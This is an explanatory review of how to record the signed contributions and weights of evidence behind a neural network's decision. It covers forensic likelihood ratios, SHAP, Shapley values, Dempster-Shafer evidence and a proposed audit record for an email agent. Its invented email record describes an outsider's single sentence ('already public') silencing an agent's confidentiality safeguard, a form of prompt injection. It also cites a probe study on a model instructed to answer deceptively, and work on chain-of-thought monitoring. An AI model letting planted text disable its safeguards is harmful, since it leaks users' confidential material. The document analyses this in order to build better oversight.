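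BA-LR is less accurate than a conventional system. In *Describing the phonetics in the underlying speech attributes*, Ben-Amor, Bonastre and colleagues (2023) measured an error rate of 3.7% for BA-LR on a set of celebrity interviews, compared with 1.37% for a similar network without binary attributes.

It is also hard to say what the attributes are, since the network found them by itself. Ben-Amor and colleagues tried to describe each one with measurements such as pitch and loudness. Millot, Ponchard and colleagues (2025), in *Using gender, phonation and age to interpret automatically discovered speech attributes*, tested whether the attributes could predict more familiar traits. A simple classifier using them identified the speaker's gender correctly in 86% of recordings. It was less accurate for age group (45%) and type of voice, such as creaky or breathy (49%). Each of these had three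 categories, so guessing would give about 33%. The test used only 16 speakers. Attributes 144 and 193 each helped to predict two of the three traits. So an examiner can state how much attribute 144 contributed, but might struggle to explain to a jury what it is.

### Training a network to produce likelihood ratios

A different approach builds the likelihoods into the network. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (Vergeer, September 2026) applied it to glass fragments, using measurements of 18 chemical elements in 1,053 panes from real cases. The model has one level for the variation between measurements of the same pane and another for the variation between panes, so it can separate the two parts of a likelihood ratio, which are how similar the fragments are and how typical such glass is.

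Statisticians usually fit this model by making the observed data as probable as possible. Real glass doesn't follow the model's bell curves closely, so the resulting ratios are poorly calibrated. Vergeer instead trained the model as a neural network, adjusting its parameters to lower Cllr directly. The best version reached an average Cllr of 0.034, compared with 0.15 for an earlier system of the same type on similar German data. A conventional model with a calibration step afterwards did better, at 0.022, but that step loses the separation between similarity and typicality.

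In a typical run, a few very high ratios for fragments from different panes made the system worse than no information when the prior odds were 1 to 1,000 or lower, even though its average loss was low. Prior odds that low are plausible in a criminal case.

The final log-ratio is a sum over 18 learned axes, each a combination of elements, and Vergeer examined them one at a time. Some axes had a Cllr above 1, which means that on their own they performed worse than providing no evidence at all. Yet removing them from one model made that model perform worse overall. In some versions, certain axes gave nearly every pair of fragments a negative score, whether or not the two came from the same pane, and other axes offset this for same-pane pairs.

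In a tally of evidence for and against a match, an axis that contributes −1 to every pair adds 1 to the gross total against, even though it doesn't help distinguish one pair from another. Subtracting each axis's average over a suitable reference set would remove such constants from the list of contributions, and their sum could be recorded as a separate offset.

### Testing LIME and SHAP

Weight of evidence can also test explanations from other methods. Some attribution methods use random sampling, so their scores differ from run to run. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, ran LIME and SHAP repeatedly on the same input and asked how strongly the runs supported a hypothesis such as "these three inputs are the relevant ones".

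For each run, they pick the inputs with the highest scores. If p is the share of runs that pick exactly the hypothesised set, and the set contains k inputs, then

weight = log [p / (1 − p)] − log [q / (1 − q)], where q = 1/2ᵏ

With three inputs, q is 1/8. If 45 of 50 runs pick the set, the weight is log 9 + log 7, or about 4.1 nats. If all 50 runs pick it, the weight is infinite.

The hypothesis can come from outside knowledge. For a model that predicts who survived the Titanic, the researchers used "sex and ticket class" as the hypothesis. Every LIME run picked those two inputs for 27 of the 50 passengers, and some runs picked them for the other 23. SHAP gave the same answer on every run, picking them for 23 passengers and something else for 27.

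The hypothesis can also be the method's own average explanation, in which case the weight measures stability. On four datasets, Conti and colleagues tested 50 inputs each and counted those where every run agreed:

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 5 | 50 |
| Heart disease | 11 | 25 |
| Mobile phones | 0 | 41 |
| Customer churn | 5 | 50 |

SHAP was much more consistent. But a method that gives the same wrong explanation every time also gets an infinite weight, so the weight measures only how consistent a method's explanations are.

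The size of a finite weight is hard to interpret because the prior q counts every set that includes the three inputs, while p counts only exact matches. In one experiment, each run selected three of ten inputs, so a random choice would match a given set once in 120 runs on average. A set that came up in 10% of runs would be twelve times as common as chance, yet its weight would be about −0.25.

The selection step assumes that scores are zero or higher, for example because the researchers have taken absolute values, so the direction of the scores is lost before the method begins. If LIME gave an input a score of +0.4 in one run and −0.4 in the next, both runs would select it, and the method could report perfect stability. The sign of the resulting weight shows whether the runs support the hypothesis, not whether the input supports the prediction. A hypothesis such as "these inputs are relevant,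 and this one counts against the prediction" would keep the direction, with few other changes to the method.

### Weighing inputs rather than components

Most of this work weighs inputs or named attributes without examining what happens inside the network. Two of the extensions that Conti and colleagues describe take much the same approach, one weighing recognisable concepts in an image and the other weighing a person's or robot's actions so far to infer the goal.

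An accurate description of a model's inputs may explain little about its decision. Baali, Bisht and colleagues (2026) built *CoLMbo-SV*, a language model that compares two voices and writes a report in a format modelled on forensic casework. In those reports, 82% of the numerical claims matched measurements of the recordings. The researchers then looked inside the system to find which acoustic properties affected its decision. The reports showed little tendency to discuss the properties that mattered for the particular pair of voices. The sensitivity measure used absolute values, so it could not show whether a property pushed the decision toward "same speaker" or away from it.

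BA-LR and Vergeer's model are partial exceptions, since their weights of evidence are assigned to quantities the network learned. In BA-LR, these quantities are outputs of the last layer, and the weights don't show which earlier components switched an attribute on or held it at zero. Vergeer's model has no deep stack of layers to trace. In 2019, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggested treating aspects of the model itself, such as its parameters, as evidence, but left the idea for future work.

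## Can a component's contribution be read as a weight of evidence?

Treating a model's own components as evidence is attractive because direct logit attribution and Bayes' rule have the same form:

log-odds of the action = offset + sum of contributions

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + sum of weights of evidence

Contributions and weights of evidence measure different things, so it would often be wrong to relabel the email agent's contributions as "evidence for sending" and "evidence against". The mistake is easy to make because in both sums, positive terms favour the action, negative terms oppose it, and the unit can be the nat.

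### One run or many

The cautious head's contribution of −3.5 nats is a fact about one computation, and an engineer can calculate it from a single run. Whether the head's activity is evidence that the agent will send the email depends on many runs:

weight = log [P(head active | agent sends) / P(head active | agent asks)]

Suppose the engineer logs 1,000 drafts. The agent sends 800 and asks about 200. The head is strongly active in 40 of the drafts it sends (5%) and 100 of those it asks about (50%), so the likelihood ratio is 1/10 and the weight is −2.3 nats. A different mix of emails could change that weight, but the contribution on the original draft would still be −3.5.

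If the agent samples its choice between sending and asking from the model's probabilities, the model's log-odds are the correct posterior log-odds for anyone who knows every component's output. The offset plus all the contributions then equals the prior log-odds plus the total weight of evidence, but individual contributions need not equal the corresponding weights.

### An input that helps without being evidence

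Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simple example with two inputs. A signal z is either +1 or −1, and η is noise unrelated to it:

x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal exactly, so the best score gives x₂ a coefficient of −1. But x₂ is pure noise, and a classifier that used only x₂ would do no better than chance.

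In a more general version, the noise in the two inputs is correlated rather than identical, which keeps the log-odds finite. Suppose the two signals are equally likely, the noise in each input has a standard deviation of 5/3, and the correlation is 0.8. The best log-odds for z = +1 against z = −1 are then 2x₁ − 1.6x₂. If x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 2, the numbers in nats are:

| Input | Contribution | Weight if seen first | Weight if seen second |
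|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 3 | +6.0 | +2.16 | +2.80 |
| x₂ = 2 | −3.2 | 0 | +0.64 |

The contributions add up to +2.8, and so do the weights of evidence, whichever input is considered first. But x₂ contributes −3.2 to the score, while its weight of evidence is zero on its own and favors z = +1 once x₁ is known. It favors z = +1 because, given x₁ = 3, we expect x₂ to be about 1.6 if z = +1 and about 3.2 if z = −1, and the observed value of 2 is closer to 1.6.

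Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their model, the glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate intake, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. After an average breakfast (C = 60), a reading of 140 favours diabetes by 4.4 nats. After a very large one (C = 110), the same reading counts against diabetes by 3.6 nats, because the food explains it. Carbohydrates therefore get a negative score, although one large breakfast obviously doesn't protect anyone from diabetes.

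Statisticians call inputs like x₂ and the breakfast suppressor variables. They have no association with the target, but they improve a prediction by cancelling noise in another input. The cautious head is a suppressor in a different sense, because its contribution is negative. The two senses only partly overlap. For example, the contribution −1.6x₂ is positive when the noise is negative, so this suppressor variable promotes z = +1 on half of all inputs. Martin and Haufe also note that a feature can get a negative score because it actually lowers the target, and that statisticians' definitions of a suppressor variable partly contradict one another.

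Copy suppression may be a real case in which a component's contribution and its weight of evidence have opposite signs. Attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small lowers a word's logit when the network is about to predict that word. Over many prompts, the model probably produces a word more often when the head strongly suppresses it. The head's contribution would then be negative and its weight of evidence positive.

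### Should an attribution method give x₂ a score?

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give x₂ a nonzero score. Wilming and colleagues treat this as an error, since they define a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. The Pattern method avoids it by replacing each feature's coefficient with the covariance between that feature and the model's score, which is zero for x₂. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the method to models that are only approximately linear around one input.

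Whether x₂ should get a score of zero depends on what the reader wants to know. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its relation to the target, either of which can be called importance. A doctor looking for signs of disease wants to know the relation to the target. An engineer planning an ablation needs to know the influence, and would be misled by a zero because removing x₂ leaves the noise in the model's output.

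Scoring each input alone also fails in some cases. In one of Gjølbye and colleagues' test problems, the label depends only on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. Neither of the two inputs that carry these signals gives any information about the label by itself.

### Contribution without evidence, and evidence without contribution

In trained networks too, a component's contribution can differ from its weight of evidence. *Every Component Is a Lookup* traces the credit for a prediction back through GPT-2 Small on the name task. Components in the first layer received a lot of credit whether or not the prompt contained the task, while components needed for the task received much less on control prompts. A component that adds the same amount on every prompt has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its weight of evidence is zero however large its contribution.

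Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer trained to count objects and found activations that carried evidence about the count without contributing to the model's answer. In the final layers, a linear probe on a single patch containing an object could predict the total with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing that patch's activation with one from an image with a different total did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes on such patches were much less accurate, but replacing one patch's activation could change the answer from one object to two.

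Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. The top 100 in the two rankings had only 12 features in common. The team then ablated sets of about 23 features:

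| Features removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 10.5% |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 5.9% |
| Random | 1.0% |

Part of the gap may come from features that align with the probe but are rarely active. When the researchers took activity into account, 16 features chosen using the probe changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 that aligned with it most closely. An engineer could therefore use a probe to find useful candidates, but would still need to ablate them.

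Both rankings also ignored the sign of each feature's contribution. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, so these features mostly promoted "True". Removing more than about 96 features had a smaller effect, because the lower-ranked features pushed in the opposite direction.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a correctly estimated weight can mislead if an engineer adds it to others. Suppose two features in the email agent both respond to the phrase "please reply":

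| Observation (invented) | Agent sends | Agent asks | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 active | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Feature 2 active | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Feature 2 active, given that feature 1 is | 99% | 90% | 1.1 |

Each feature provides 10 decibans of evidence by itself, so a plain sum gives 20. But feature 2 adds almost no evidence once feature 1 is active. The chain rule gives a joint ratio of 10 × 1.1 = 11, or 10.4 decibans. If the odds of sending start at 1 to 10, the plain sum raises them to 10 to 1 instead of the correct 1.1 to 1.

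Contributions don't have this problem. If two features each add 2.3 nats to the model's log-odds, the log-odds rise by 4.6. If the phrase doesn't justify a rise that large, the model has counted it twice, and an accurate account of the computation should show both terms.

### Averaging over orders

The chain rule gives 10.0 decibans to whichever feature comes first and 0.4 to the other. Shapley values, which come from game theory, remove this dependence by averaging over every possible order. With n items, the score for item i is

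φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(i and the items before it) − v(the items before it)]

where the sum runs over all the orders and v is the total weight of a set of items. Each of the two features gets 5.2 decibans.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) lists the properties that make this average appealing. The scores add up to the total, an item that never changes anything gets zero, and interchangeable items get equal scores. Only Shapley values have these properties and also combine linearly when a model is a weighted sum of other models.

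However, the calculation needs v for every subset of the items, and the 24 suppressing heads that Gao and Gao ablated in Qwen3-4B have about 17 million subsets. Researchers usually sample some of the orders instead, which adds noise.

The average also doesn't show how the items interact. Two independent features worth 5.2 decibans each would get the same scores as the two near-copies, but removing one independent feature lowers the total by 5.2 decibans, while removing one near-copy lowers it by 0.4. If an item supports the action in one order and opposes it in another, its scores can cancel to an average of zero, as in any other sum of signed scores.

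Researchers also have to decide what "without this item" means. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two options, which correspond closely to contribution and evidence. Interventional Shapley values replace the missing inputs with typical values, regardless of the inputs that remain. For a linear model, each score is the coefficient times the input's difference from its average. Observational Shapley values instead use what the remaining inputs imply about the missing ones.

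Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years without using body mass index. The observational method still gave body mass index some credit, because it correlates with inputs that the model does use. In a test on loan applications, changing the inputs that the interventional method ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much more than changing those that the observational method ranked highest. But the observational method was better at identifying which of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug. The interventional method is therefore the better choice for an engineer who wants to know which inputs affected the model's output, though it can test the model on impossible combinations, such as a person listed as both never married and a husband.

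Frye and colleagues also let users give some orders more weight than others, for example by putting causes before their effects. In a model that predicted income from census data, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but it had the largest value of any input when it came before marital status, occupation and other inputs it may influence.

A network's layers run in sequence, which gives a natural order for counting evidence. Each component would be credited with the evidence it adds to what earlier layers already provide, so a late component that copies an earlier one would get almost no credit. Direct logit attribution can instead give the copy most of the credit.

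### More than two options

Contributions add up exactly when the comparison is between two tokens. The log-odds of action A against everything else are

z(A) − log Σ exp(z(j))

where the sum runs over every other option j. The logarithm of a sum doesn't split into one term per component.

Suppose an agent can send an email, ask a question or delete the draft, and all three logits start at zero. One component lowers the "ask" logit by 3 and another lowers the "delete" logit by 3. Either component alone raises the log-odds of sending against the other two options by 0.64 nats, but together they raise them by 3.0 nats, because suppressing one alternative has little effect while the other is still available.

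Noé and colleagues extend the additive form of Bayes' rule beyond two hypotheses by treating all the log-ratios together as a vector. They note that statisticians long thought this couldn't be done. An engineer could do something similar by listing each component's contribution to "send" against "ask" in one column and to "send" against "delete" in another. Each column would sum exactly to the log-odds for its pair, but neither would give the log-odds of "send" against all the alternatives at once.

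### A shared scale and uncertain calibration

The final normalisation divides every contribution by the same number, ρ. Suppose a component writes in a direction that doesn't separate sending from asking, but makes ρ 25% larger. Its own contribution is zero, yet the cautious head's contribution shrinks from −3.5 to −2.8, and the agent's net score falls from +1.3 to +1.04. An unrelated forensic finding would not weaken the other evidence in this way. Removing a component can also change the other contributions through self-repair.

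The model's probabilities may also be miscalibrated, depending on which hypothesis they are taken to describe. If the agent samples its action from its own probabilities, a 79% chance of sending is by construction a correct forecast of what it will do. If the developer always takes the more likely option, the agent will certainly send. In both cases, how often sending is the right choice remains unknown, and modern neural networks tend to be overconfident about such questions.

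Tests on known cases can reveal overconfidence. If the log-odds are consistently twice as large as they should be, halving the offset and every contribution corrects the total, and the parts still add up to it. If the correction is nonlinear, there is no single correct way to divide it among the components.

### Keeping the two totals apart

Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, offers a more modest way to treat contributions as evidence. Dempster–Shafer theory extends probability by allowing some belief to remain uncommitted instead of assigning all of it to particular options. Denœux shows that a logistic regression, or the last layer of a neural classifier, does the same arithmetic as this theory's rule for combining evidence. With two classes, each feature φⱼ has a signed weight

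wⱼ = βⱼφⱼ + αⱼ

where βⱼ is the classifier's coefficient and αⱼ is a share of its constant term. The positive weights add up to w⁺, and the sizes of the negative ones add up to w⁻. Only the difference affects the probability, but the separate totals give two further quantities:

conflict κ = [1 − exp(−w⁺)] · [1 − exp(−w⁻)]

uncommitted belief = exp(−w⁺ − w⁻) / (1 − κ)

Conflict is high only if both totals are large. The table applies the formulas to the two email agents from the first section and to two more invented ones:

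| Agent | For | Against | Probability of sending | Conflict | Uncommitted belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the cautious head | 5.0 | 3.7 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| With one promoter | 1.3 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Evenly divided | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| With no evidence | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |

Denœux illustrates the difference with data on heart attacks. A young man with high cholesterol has evidence on both sides, while a man near the cut-off for both age and cholesterol has little evidence either way. The ordinary probability is close to 50% for both. One decision rule from the theory left 42.2% of cases undecided and got 12.0% wrong, compared with 31.4% wrong when the classifier had to decide every case. Setting aside all the cases with probabilities near 50% might work about as well.

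The weights in Denœux's method come from the classifier's coefficients, not from how often a feature occurs with each outcome, so they are not Good's weights of evidence, although they add up in a similar way. The method groups contributions into two totals but doesn't turn them into likelihood ratios. It also assumes that the features are independent pieces of evidence, so two near-copies of the same feature count twice.

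A further problem is that the data determine only the sum of the constants αⱼ. Weights of +2 and 0 give the same prediction as +3 and −1, but the conflict is 0 in the first case and 0.60 in the second. Denœux chooses the constants that minimize the sum of the squared weights over the training data. In effect, this measures each feature from its training average and divides the remaining constant equally among the features.

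*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the last layer of four models that answer questions about images. It used conflict and ignorance (its measure of missing evidence) to separate wrong or harmful answers from good ones. The average AUROC was 0.812 for conflict and 0.783 for ignorance, compared with 0.707 for the best existing method.

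Conflict was better at detecting hallucinations, with an average of 0.761 against 0.657 for ignorance, while ignorance was better on unfamiliar kinds of images, at 0.948 against 0.894. But for one of the four models, InternVL2.5, ignorance was better at detecting hallucinations, at 0.768 against 0.611. The ignorance formula counts only opposing evidence, so it can be high even when a model has plenty of evidence for its answer.

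Huang and colleagues treat each number in the final activation vector as a piece of evidence. An engineer could use heads, MLP layers or learned features instead, which would change the totals. If a head's contribution of +1 consists of features worth +6 and −5, dividing the head into features adds 5 to both the positive and negative totals without changing the prediction. In a network with thousands of components, both totals could be so large that κ is close to 1 on almost every input. The totals would then be more informative than κ, but engineers could compare them between runs only if they divided the network the same way each time.

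## What would a signed, auditable account contain, and how could it be checked?

No published system seems to record what pushed a language model toward and away from an action in a form that others can check. But researchers have tested most of the necessary parts separately, and it should be possible to combine them into a record of a single action.

### What the record contains

| Field | Reason for including it |
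|---|---|
| Action and named alternative | A different alternative can reverse a sign |
| Model version, prompt and feature set | Another engineer needs them to repeat the calculation |
| Starting log-odds and reference data | An entry measured from an average differs from one measured from zero |
| Sign and size of each entry | Size alone hides the direction |
| Method for each entry | Direct attribution and ablation can disagree, even about the sign |
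| Uncertainty of each entry | The same component can behave differently on a slightly different prompt |
| Gross totals for and against | Strong conflict and no conflict can give the same net score |
| Net score | It gives the probability of the action |
| Unexplained remainder | A large one could overturn the rest of the account |
| Silent features that other features hold down | They contribute nothing, but releasing one might change the action |

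The numbers have to satisfy

log-odds of the action = starting log-odds + total for − total against + remainder

The remainder covers components too small to list, plus any reconstruction error. Where possible, the record should also split the remainder by sign. A remainder of +0.2 could be the sum of +0.9 and −0.7, which is harmless, or of +6.0 and −5.8, which would mean the record omits most of the conflict.

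The record can't list every silent feature, because most features are silent on any one prompt. Anthropic's researchers have suggested looking for silent features that a single ablation would switch on. Swain and Dutta's measures of encoder alignment and suppression strength also work on silent features and could narrow the search.

A reviewer also needs to know that nobody edited the record later. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) proposes a cryptographic signature for each decision that covers the inputs, the prediction, the attributions and the policy version. A ledger links the records, so an auditor can verify one record out of 10,000 with about three additional hashes (short digital fingerprints). The proposal covers attributions to input features, but the same method should work for a network's components. A signature shows only that the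 numbers have not changed since they were signed, so it cannot reveal an attribution that was wrong from the start.

### Separate columns for causes and evidence

The record needs one column for what a component does to the action and another for what an observer can infer from its activity, because neither number determines the other. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved a general version of this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Suppose an engineer has logged a network's activations and outputs on many prompts, and a second network is identical except for an extra term. The term is zero for every logged activation but grows along some direction in which the logged activations never vary. Both networks would produce the same log, and therefore the same correlations and probes. But an ablation that moves the activations along that direction would have different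 effects in the two networks. The difference could be arbitrarily large and have either sign, so the log alone can't determine the size or sign of the ablation's effect.

Engineers with access to the network can measure the effect. Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the effect of ablating a single feature, using four combinations of a model and a sparse autoencoder. Among ablations that had any effect, predictions from the model's gradients had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, compared with only 17–35% for predictions from a linear probe. The probe did worse than guessing, probably because it read only the last token of the prompt and so predicted no change for features active elsewhere.

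In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an observational method ranked first made almost no difference, but removing the one it ranked 23rd, a suppressor, raised the probability to 0.403, an increase of about 0.23 nats in log-odds.

### A completed record

The following invented record extends the email agent example from the first section. It adds the components that the earlier table left out, which contribute a net +0.2, and one silent feature.

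| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Action | Send the drafted reply |
| Alternative | Ask the user for confirmation first |
| Starting log-odds for contributions | 0, measured from zero |
| Reference data for evidence | 1,000 logged drafts: 800 sent, 200 asked about |
| Starting log-odds for evidence | log(800/200) = +1.4 |
| Log-odds from the model's logits | +1.5 |

The entries are in nats. The range covers the middle 95% of direct contributions over 200 reworded versions of the prompt, and the removal column gives the change in the log-odds of sending when the engineer replaces the component's output with its average:

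| Component (invented) | Direct contribution | Range | Effect of removal | Weight of evidence from the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head that picks up the request to reply | +4.0 | +2.9 to +5.2 | −2.6 | +0.4 |
| MLP layer that favours finishing a task | +1.0 | +0.1 to +1.8 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Head that responds to an unfamiliar recipient | −3.5 | −4.6 to −2.1 | +2.9 | −2.3 |
| MLP layer with a slight lean toward asking | −0.2 | −0.9 to +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
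| Remainder | +0.2 (+0.9 and −0.7) | – | – | – |

The arithmetic for the direct contributions is

total for = 4.0 + 1.0 = 5.0

total against = 3.5 + 0.2 = 3.7

net score = 0 + 5.0 − 3.7 + 0.2 = +1.5

which gives a probability of sending of 0.82. The last column has no total, because the weights may overlap and adding them could count the same evidence twice. The MLP layer that favours finishing a task has a weight of zero because it is equally active whether the agent sends or asks, although it adds a full nat to the log-odds of sending.

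The silent feature has its own entry:

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Feature | Confidential material |
| Activation | 0 (threshold 2) |
| Input from promoters and suppressors | +6 and −5, net +1 |
| Main suppressor | A feature for statements that something is already public |
| Log-odds of sending with that suppression blocked | −0.7 |

The record shows considerable evidence against sending, nearly all of it from one head. A reviewer who saw only the +1.5 would miss this and think that the agent was fairly sure about sending. Removing that head would raise the log-odds to +4.4 and the probability of sending to about 0.99. The draft is also unusual because, in the logs, the agent asked for confirmation on 100 of the 140 drafts where this head was strongly active.

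The silent feature is probably the most important entry. If the feature for "already public" had not suppressed it, the probability of sending would have been about 0.33, so the agent would more likely have asked than sent. The reviewer would want to know who wrote that the material was public. If the recipient wrote it, an outsider may have switched off one of the agent's safeguards with a single sentence. A list of active components could easily miss this suppression, because the suppressing feature may contribute nothing directly to the choice between sending and asking.

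### Five checks, from cheap to expensive

| Check | What failure would look like in the email record |
|---|---|
| 1. The entries add up to the observed log-odds | They add up to +1.5, but the model's logits give +0.4 |
| 2. Removing an entry moves the log-odds in the stated direction | Removing the cautious head makes sending less likely |
| 3. Signs hold across resampled inputs | The cautious head's range runs from −4.0 to +2.0 |
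| 4. Joint removals match the prediction | Removing the two large heads should leave +1.8 but leaves −1.5 |
| 5. Stated strengths are calibrated on held-out runs | A weight of −2.3 is worth only −1.4 on new drafts |

The first check always passes if the engineer defines the remainder as whatever is missing, so the engineer should calculate the remainder separately or set a limit on it in advance. The total must also match the original model. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the scores' disagreement with a simplified stand-in for the model (additivity error) from their disagreement with the model itself (attribution error). A record that uses transcoder features can have no additivity error and still give the wrong log-odds for the model.

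Remainders in real networks can be large. Anthropic's researchers measure "completeness", which is roughly the share of influence in an attribution graph that comes from features and input tokens rather than reconstruction errors. One of their example graphs, made with a set of 10 million features, scored 0.80. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applies the same measure to 300 held-out conversations of two to six turns, so the measure is practical for texts longer than a single prompt. But because completeness is a share of influence, a reviewer would still need the remainder in nats to know whether it could change the action.

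An entry that fails the second check may still be correct about a component's direct contribution, so the record also gives the effect of removing the component. Someone deciding whether to disable the component should rely on that effect.

The third check matters because effects vary widely between prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports exact effects for the edges of GPT-2 Small on the name task. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, a faster gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the scores were normally distributed, an edge's score would have the opposite sign to its mean on about 2% of prompts with the exact calculation and at least 16% with the estimate. Estimation error may also explain some of the sign flips Nikankin and colleagues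 found. An exact calculation on fewer prompts may therefore be better than a fast estimate on many.

Removing several components together can reveal effects that removing them one at a time misses. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines language models that swap plus and minus signs in mathematical working. Removing any single attention head cut the written sign's lead over the opposite sign by at most 0.46 logits. Removing a single MLP layer cut it by at most 0.63 logits in every model except Llama, where removing one layer cut it by 3.46. But removing the identified MLP layers together cut the lead by between 0.9 and 7.1 logits in three of the five models, more than removing random sets of layers did.

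One solution is to calculate the entries from joint removals in the first place. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, studied ten models that name the main object in a picture. In one of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference in 80% of cases. The researchers therefore blocked the flow of image information through many random groups of heads and fitted

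logit ≈ b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

where xᵢ is 1 if head i is intact and 0 if it is blocked. Each θᵢ is a signed score. The fitted sums had a correlation of more than 0.88 with the actual logits in all ten models, so a simple signed sum can describe joint removals fairly well, at least on an easy task.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) turns this into a general test by using the sum of a set's scores to predict the effect of removing the set. Researchers can correlate the predicted and actual effects over many sets. Doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged, so they should also compare the sizes of the predicted and actual effects.

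The fifth check needs new data. Suppose the cautious head is strongly active in 10% of new drafts that the agent sends and 40% of those it asks about. The likelihood ratio is then 1/4 rather than the recorded 1/10, and the engineer should change the weight from −2.3 to −1.4. Cllr would measure how much the record overstates the evidence across many such weights.

### AuditForecast

The closest working precedent is AuditForecast, a forecasting tool introduced in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026). It makes a language-model agent write each forecast as a list of signed adjustments to a base probability. The agent first estimates the base probability, using a quantitative model if a suitable one exists, and records the method, data and assumptions. It then lists factors that the base probability leaves out. For each one, it must give the evidence, explain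 why the base probability doesn't already include it, and state an odds multiplier. It must also merge factors that share a cause, which guards against double counting. A fixed formula then multiplies the base odds by these multipliers.

One question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. The agent's multipliers convert directly into nats:

| Entry | Odds or multiplier | Nats |
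|---|---|---|
| Base probability of 0.236, from a model of share prices | 0.308 | −1.18 |
| Weak stock-index futures overnight | 0.85 | −0.16 |
| Repeated failure to stay above $300 | 0.78 | −0.25 |
| Strong earnings and a share buyback | 1.12 | +0.11 |
| **Final probability of 0.19** | **0.229** | **−1.48** |

The shares did not close above $300. Three other agents, which weighed the evidence in ordinary prose, had given probabilities of 0.75, 0.45 and 0.43.

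With GPT-5.4, AuditForecast had a Brier score of 0.123 (lower is better) on 562 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compared with 0.134 for a standard search agent and 0.149 for the market's own prices. On 220 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, the scores were 0.087, 0.103 and 0.106, in the same order. With Gemini 3 Flash, AuditForecast still beat the search agent on Kalshi but did worse than the market.

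It is less clear which parts of the method help. On 37 events, the score rose from 0.076 to between 0.081 and 0.082 when the researchers dropped the check for overlap with the base probability or the check for shared causes, or when they replaced the multiplication with prose or with adding probabilities. With so few events, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Since every factor has its own number, Cao and colleagues could also look for systematic errors. For questions about share prices, another language model compared the factors with what happened afterwards. It rated 73% of them as having the right direction and 66% as having a reasonable size, and found that the agent overstated factors more often than it understated them. The 73% is a rough figure, because sound evidence sometimes points to the wrong outcome. For example, most throws of Good's loaded die count against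 the die being loaded.

The multipliers are the agent's written judgements, and the study did not test whether they match anything inside the network. But the final probability comes from the list. By contrast, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that nobody can compute a model's output from an attribution graph alone, because the graph gives the strength of each influence but not the function that produces it. The email record has the same limitation. Its entries add up to +1.5 for this draft, but they can't be used to predict what the agent would do with another one.

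### Stating which links have evidence

A second precedent, for reporting evidence, is the "licensing statement" that Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. It would accompany any claim about overseeing a model through its written reasoning. The statement names the property claimed and the material examined, then lists every link between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict. Tests may support a link or fail to support it, or the researchers may assume it. A conclusion is licensed if tests support every link it needs, licensed conditionally if some of those links are assumed, and not licensed if tests fail to support any one of them.

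Their two case studies show why the links need separate tests. In the first, a model looked for security flaws in code. Removing a direction associated with identifying a flaw changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, so this part of the computation had some influence on the answer. Yet a jury of three language models, which saw the reasoning and a reference answer, gave the right grade to only 42% of the analyses. Grading every analysis "correct" would have been right for 53%.

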